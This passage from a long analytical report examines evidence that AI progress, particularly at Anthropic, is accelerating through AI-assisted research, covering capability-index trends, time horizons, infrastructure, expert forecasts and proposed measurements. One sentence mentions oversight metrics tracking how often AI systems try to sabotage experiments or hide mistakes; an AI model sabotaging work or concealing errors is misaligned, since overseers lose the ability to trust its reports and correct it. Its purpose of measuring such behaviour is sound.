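Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation, but argues that the unreleased models do not, because they continue the steeper trend and adding them raised the estimate instead of lowering it. METR also says that newer internal models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

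Capabilities may have both jumped at Mythos Preview and begun to improve faster. When dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph with a jump at that model, the data fitted well if the slope also became 1.63 times as steep. Delaying the change in slope by ten weeks, to give researchers time to make use of the new model, raised the figure to 1.69. The Opus models alone rose by nearly 35 points a year, but they could not keep that up for long without overtaking the Mythos models. They may have been catching up by being trained on the larger models' outputs. dprkay tentatively concludes that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double the old rate only recently. The error bars are large, and dprkay acknowledges that the whole pattern might be noise.

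### The rest of the frontier

If Anthropic's pace of progress doubles, the frontier as a whole advances faster only once Anthropic is ahead. Until then, part of its progress is catching up with the leader. On the public index, the frontier still takes a little over four months to gain 5 points.

The capability frontier can also steepen without any company speeding up, if a company on a faster trend overtakes the leader. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in revenue. The combined revenue of frontier companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

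To test for acceleration in capabilities, Epoch AI fitted seven types of trend, including a single straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves that get steadily steeper. These trends can imply different forecasts. If Anthropic's slope rose once, from 15 to 29 points a year, the company should gain about 29 points in the coming year. If the slope is doubling every year, it should gain about 42. A few years of noisy scores are often not enough to tell the two apart.

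Time horizons show an earlier acceleration. The first three rows below come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), the fourth from *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data from early 2026, and the last from Kinniment and colleagues.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Longer historical trend | 210 days | 3.3× |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
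| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5× |
| Early 2026 | 3.6 months | 10× |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10× |

Time horizons now double in about half the time they did historically, with no sign of a further speed-up during 2026. The lack of a further speed-up is only weak evidence against METR's finding about Anthropic, because the trend combines several developers, leaves out unreleased models and comes from a changing set of tasks. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027 once that training took up a sizeable share of compute. The slowdown had not happened by November. Reinforcement learning may have kept producing large gains for longer than expected, or help from AI may have made up for its shrinking gains.

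The growth rate could be too low if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler could not test. In that case, the human times for long tasks are too short, and so are the newest models' horizons.

Other evidence suggests that the horizons greatly overstate the length of tasks that AI can complete in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside the two companies. Naam converts the September 2026 frontier on the ECI into a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply.

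The gap may be smaller than it looks. If a fifth of real requests are impossible as written, no model can reach 80 per cent, whatever the task's length. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two. Anthropic has not published comparable data. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, so a doubling on those tasks is compatible with much slower improvement in ordinary research work.

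### Twice as fast on which scale?

A rise from 15 to 29 points a year means the pace of progress has roughly doubled only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down. There is no independent way to check this. If each point gained since October 2025 represents about half as much improvement as an earlier point, the pace has been steady.

The spacing of the points comes from the statistical model and its assumptions about how hard the benchmarks are, which is why METR's ratio varies so much between analyses. The benchmarks also change over time. dprkay suspects that the index tends to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and developers train models with the latest benchmarks in mind. Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation, so fewer tasks now separate its best models.

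The apparent size of the acceleration depends on the unit. On the public index, tenfold more training compute corresponds to about 15 points. If that also holds for the AECI, Anthropic's effective compute used to grow about 10-fold a year and now grows about 86-fold. The points and the compute figures describe the same data, and "twice as fast" is correct only for the logarithm of effective compute. Converting points into hours of human work is riskier still. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* predicted a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview from its ECI score. The highest that Kinniment and colleagues report for any public model in November, on new and harder tasks, is 27 hours.

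The time needed for a fixed gain has the same weakness as a measure. A 5-point gain at Anthropic may now take two months instead of four, but the two gains are not necessarily equally useful.

### The part that infrastructure could have played

METR found no speed-up in the growth of training compute, which limits one way that AI-tuned infrastructure could have contributed to any acceleration in capability progress. If METR counted the operations that chips performed, kernels that made training runs bigger would have shown up as faster growth in training compute. If it counted chips and time instead, the same kernels would look like better software. Faster experiments and cheaper inference count as software progress on either definition.

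With software's share at 54 per cent, METR's ratio of 1.9 requires software progress to be about 2.7 times as fast as before. The table gives rough estimates of how much of that rise AI's infrastructure work would explain, on a logarithmic scale, if it got more research out of the same chips than engineers would have without AI. The middle column uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 on compute. The last column assumes that AI does all the research labour, so it is an upper limit.

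| Extra work from the same chips | Share explained, experiments only | Share explained, experiments and AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 20% | 8% | 19% |
| 50% | 19% | 41% |
| 100% | 32% | 71% |

Google's published saving of 1 per cent in training time would explain very little of the acceleration. OpenAI's 20 per cent reduction in serving costs, if it applied to all research computing, would let the same chips do 25 per cent more work, which would explain between a tenth and just under a quarter of the acceleration. To explain most of it, AI would have had to nearly double the useful output of every chip within about a year, on top of the engineers' usual gains. That is possible for experiments, which often leave chips idle, but no company has reported a gain close to that size.

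Public data cannot separate the effect of better infrastructure from that of better training ideas. A better training idea and a faster kernel that allows more experiments both raise the next model's score on the index. Bot Mutiny notes that METR's assessment does not break down the acceleration, or AI's contribution to it, by stage of training. The labour uplift in Cotra's calculation also includes engineers who fix crashed jobs and tune kernels, so adding an infrastructure share to it would count some of the work twice. To separate the effects, Anthropic would have to publish how many operations it gets from a chip-hour, how many experiments it runs on a given number of chips, and which of the improvements in both came from AI.

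## Expert forecasts and the measurements they lack

Forecasters lack most of these figures. They rely on benchmarks, economic models and staff surveys and, since November, on METR's conclusions about Anthropic, which outsiders cannot fully check.

### A tripled pace before 2029

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study with 18 participants. Eight were experts in AI forecasting, five of whom had a technical background in the field. The other ten were superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records on general questions but are not AI specialists.

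METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median answer was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

This test is demanding. If training compute grew four- to fivefold a year in those six years and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grew 12- to 15-fold a year, or roughly 3 to 11 million-fold in total. Achieving the same total in two years would require growth of 1,700- to 3,400-fold a year. The last two-year period that counts runs from January 2027 to the end of 2028. If progress began that period at twice the old pace and sped up steadily, it would have to reach four times the old pace by the end to average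 three times that pace.

No benchmark covers such a wide range of ability, so METR told participants to imagine a panel of experts comparing the models' economic value. Some participants still seem to have understood the question differently.

METR also asked how the forecasts would change if AI reached certain milestones. If AI systems beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median probability of a tripled pace would hardly change, at 20.5 per cent, while the superforecasters' would rise to 18 per cent. This would remove most of the disagreement between the groups, but both would still think a tripled pace unlikely. The forecasts would change little if AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many participants already expected that. Both groups thought post-training was the part of AI development most likely to speed up.

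With so few participants, replacing a handful of them could have changed either median a lot. On several questions, individual answers differed by orders of magnitude.

### Later forecasts of different events

In May 2026 Clark estimated at least a 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. Clark based the forecast mainly on public benchmarks. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench, the best score rose from about 2 per cent in late 2023 to 94 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. On CORE-Bench, where AI systems rerun the code behind published papers and answer questions about the results, the best score rose from 21.5 to 95.5 per cent in 15 months.

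Clark's main doubt was whether AI could come up with radical new ideas, partly because of its modest record on open mathematical problems. That reason is out of date because AI systems have since solved much harder problems. But Clark also suspected that mathematics and computer science might suit AI unusually well, which may still be true.

In February 2026, Anson Ho wrote for Epoch AI that progress would speed up after AI took over AI research, but he gave only about a 15 per cent chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year. Higher estimates of the rate of software progress made a software intelligence explosion look likelier to him, but evidence that the gains depend on scale outweighed them. Ho is usually sceptical in this debate, but his forecast falls within the range of 10 to 40 per cent that Forethought, which takes such an explosion very seriously, gives for much the same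 event.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has had the biggest recent change of mind. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts and somewhat more confidence in them. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

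They calculate from METR's figures that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, close to the 1.6 worked out earlier. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4 per cent.

Their methods produce dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest comes from running their model many times and keeping only the runs that match the 1.7. The latest comes from extending staff members' own estimates of their uplift. A straight-line extension of the recent trend in research taste, or judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. That method assumes Anthropic's recent pace continues without speeding up further, so the forecast for 2027 does not depend on a feedback loop that keeps getting stronger. Most of the methods draw on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own reports, so they could all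 be wrong together.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, read the same evidence and put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent. He thinks much of the sudden change in others' forecasts was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| METR's experts, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years before 2029 | 20% |
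| METR's superforecasters, August 2025 | The same | 8% |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI, February 2026 | Software improves 100,000-fold in a year once AI does the research | about 15% |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI can build its own successor by the end of 2028 | 60% or more |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | over 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% |
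| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | just under 50% |

Most of these views are compatible. Someone could accept both Clark's 60 per cent chance of full automation by the end of 2028 and Ho's 15 per cent chance that a 100,000-fold gain in a year would follow. That person would expect full automation by then, but would put the chance of both events at about 9 per cent.

### Disagreements that company records could settle

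Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project differ mainly over how far to extend Anthropic's recent trend. How far to extend it depends on how much of the speed-up comes from AI and whether AI's contribution is still growing. METR's 80 per cent is a guess, and the public cannot see what it was based on.

Ho and those who are more confident that AI progress will explode disagree about how much software can improve without larger training runs. Even the largest published experiments are more than a million times smaller than frontier training runs. Companies test new methods on much larger runs than these, so they probably know much more about the question.

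Clark's forecast depends on whether AI can supply ideas as well as engineering. Company records would show who proposed the changes that went into recent models, but outsiders see only the finished models. Benchmarks are a poor substitute for those records. In August, Lifland and colleagues admitted that nobody knows what time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

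Outsiders could do more to address the gap between METR's two groups by testing AI on month-long research projects. Those tests would be slow and expensive, but they would not require access to confidential company information.

The measurements below would help with the other disagreements. None of them would be decisive alone.

| Measurement | Would favour acceleration | Would count against it |
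|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gains at several training scales | Similar gains in small and large runs | Gains mostly in the largest runs |
| Post-training compute | Capability speeds up while this compute grows as before | Capability speeds up only when this compute does |
| Split of research spending | AI researchers take a growing share, and progress outpaces total effort | AI's share stays small, or effort grows much faster than progress |
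| Share of advances made by AI | Rising, including in data and architecture | Flat, or limited to kernels and settings |
| Research output per unit of capability | At least 15% more research effort per ECI point | Well below 15% and not rising |
| Utilisation over time | Low, and rising faster than engineers used to raise it | Flat, or already near its limit |

Data on post-training compute would help to test the rival explanation for Anthropic's speed-up, that the company scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, but very little is public. According to Epoch AI, the main published growth rate for post-training efficiency is 3× a year. That figure comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, where the company calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning.

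Simply counting AI's contributions could be misleading. Suppose a company adopts 100 improvements in a year. AI finds 60 of them, worth 0.3 per cent each, and people find 40, worth 2 per cent each. AI has found 60 per cent of the improvements but contributed only 18 per cent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. A useful figure would weight each improvement by the compute it saves, which companies often measure before adopting it.

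### Why the spending split matters twice

Cunningham and colleagues name three main gaps: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how they divide research spending, and how much AI contributes directly to research. Spending is the least obvious of these. They calculate the growth of research effort as an average of the growth of its inputs, weighted by spending:

g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

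Each g is a logarithmic growth rate and each S is a share of spending. L is staff, E is experiment compute and K is the inference compute used to run AI researchers. They found no data for S_K.

To see how much this gap matters, suppose that staff grow 2.5-fold a year, experiment compute 3.3-fold, inference compute for research 100-fold and algorithmic efficiency tenfold. Suppose also that one ECI point is worth 30 per cent more AI researchers, the top of the range given earlier, and that the response of capability to efficiency stays at 6.5.

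| | AI researchers take 2% of spending | AI researchers take 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Shares for staff and experiments | 30% and 68% | 25% and 45% |
| Growth in research effort | 3.3× a year | 8.6× a year |
| Returns to research | 1.95 | 1.07 |
| Extra research effort needed per ECI point | 8% | 14% |
| Extra research effort gained per ECI point | 0.6% | 9% |
| Strength of the feedback loop | 0.08 | 0.6 |

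A larger share for AI researchers nearly doubles the threshold, because the company is putting in far more effort for the same progress. But each gain in capability then adds 15 times as much to research, so the loop is much stronger overall. The loop stays below 1, the level at which it would sustain itself, in both versions. Depending on the AI researchers' share, which is unpublished, it is either negligible or more than halfway to that level.

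### Experiments and what they would cost

In November 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that researchers had already learned most of what they could from existing data, and that experiments would now teach them more. They proposed giving researchers random compute budgets and comparing how much each improves a model. Companies may give more chips to good ideas, which would make chips look more useful in their records than they are, and random budgets remove that problem. They also proposed testing whether methods that work in small runs still work in larger ones, and measuring how much of software progress comes from data.

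Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomise both labour and compute, but they warn that this is expensive. In a trial with 30 two-person teams, pay would come to about 1.4 million dollars if each person worked 160 hours at 150 dollars an hour. Compute would add about 1.1 million if ten teams got 1,000 dollars of it each, ten got 10,000 and ten got 100,000. The total is about a fifth of what OpenAI spent on research computing on an average day in 2024. But these compute budgets would cover only small training runs. A single run like the one in the opening example costs 48 million dollars, so few organisations could check whether the results hold at frontier scale.

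Cunningham and colleagues propose two cheaper versions. A company could use AI agents in place of the human teams, or it could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answer for both shows how far progress falls short of doubling even when neither input is scarce.

The survey would probably reveal little about σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. The production function used earlier, with compute fixed, gives these increases in research effort:

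| σ | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47× | 35× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 2× |

Managers would have to tell a 33 per cent gain from a 47 per cent one by intuition, and people have judged AI's effect on their own work much less accurately than that. With AI agents, a company could actually supply 100 times the labour, and the possible results would be far apart, so the experiment could be better as well as cheaper. But copies of one agent tend to find the same improvements, as Cunningham and Shetty illustrate with apple-picking robots. Progress might stall for lack of new ideas, which the experimenters could mistake for a shortage of chips.

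A different trial would measure how much a better model raises research productivity. A company could give its newest model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, while the others kept the previous one for a month. If the models were three ECI points apart, self-sustaining progress would require the first group to be about 2.1 times as productive as the second, based on the 29 per cent per point calculated earlier. A gain of 9 per cent per point would make it only 1.3 times as productive. The trial would need few extra chips, but a month is short for judging research, and some staff would resent losing the better model, much as METR's developers refused to work without AI.

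### Fourteen metrics

Companies could also collect useful data from their normal work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics and rate how feasible each is to collect and how commercially sensitive. Eight bear most directly on the pace of progress:

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | High | Low |
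| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff views on AI's usefulness | High | Low |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Division of compute between activities | Moderate to high | High |
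| Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate |

The other six mostly concern human oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide mistakes.

Software could record how researchers spend their time by classifying what is on their screens, if staff accepted the loss of privacy. The results would help narrow Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift.

Other metrics are harder to interpret. Compute's share of research spending rises when AI replaces people, but also when a company trains bigger models or chips get more expensive. Chan and colleagues add that most of the metrics would show automation only after it had happened. The metrics might also fail to show the most important change. If people still did a twentieth of the work at their old speed, research could be at most 20 times as fast as before. Automating that last twentieth would remove the limit but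 barely change a chart of how much work AI does.

Neither these 14 metrics nor the data requests by Cunningham and colleagues include utilisation, a serious omission for anyone studying infrastructure. Suppose a company's models were improving unusually fast. If its utilisation had risen from 30 to 60 per cent over the same period, better infrastructure would have doubled the work done by each chip. Utilisation could then rise at most another 1.7-fold, so that part of the speed-up could not last. If utilisation had stayed at 30 per cent, the speed-up would have come from elsewhere and all the potential infrastructure gains would still be available.

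### Secrecy and outside access

According to Chan and colleagues, many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024, although the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure. The companies mainly argue that such information helps rivals, and Anthropic used this argument to justify the cuts to METR's assessment.

This argument has some merit. A breakdown of compute shows competitors which kinds of training a successful company thinks are worth paying for, which could save them months of failed attempts. People who worry about an intelligence explosion also have a reason to want some secrecy, because helping the companies that are behind could speed up the whole field.

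The argument is much weaker for growth rates and ratios. A rival can learn from a growth rate how well a company is doing, but not how it gets those results. A company could publish the useful operations it gets from each chip-hour as an index, with 2024 set to 100, without revealing how many chips it has or how any kernel works. It could do the same for the number of experiments per chip. Both would be more informative about AI-tuned infrastructure than anything now public.

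Companies also have other reasons to be selective. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mentions METR's report alongside Anthropic's plan to go public in the same month, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position benefits if investors believe its progress is accelerating. Chan and colleagues worry about the opposite bias, that companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention. Governments may have to decide whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and unchecked company figures are a poor basis for that decision.

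Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the more sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals. Totals protect companies less when only a few report. If there are two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. Totals would also have hidden one of the main findings of 2026, that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while the industry's did not.

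Alternatively, a company could let outsiders examine its records and publish their conclusions, as METR did at Anthropic. This protects the company's methods, but readers have to trust one group's judgement of evidence they cannot see. Giving two or three independent groups access would take more staff time and somewhat increase the risk of leaks. If their separate estimates of AI's share of the speed-up were all near 80 per cent, forecasters would have much better grounds for relying on that figure.
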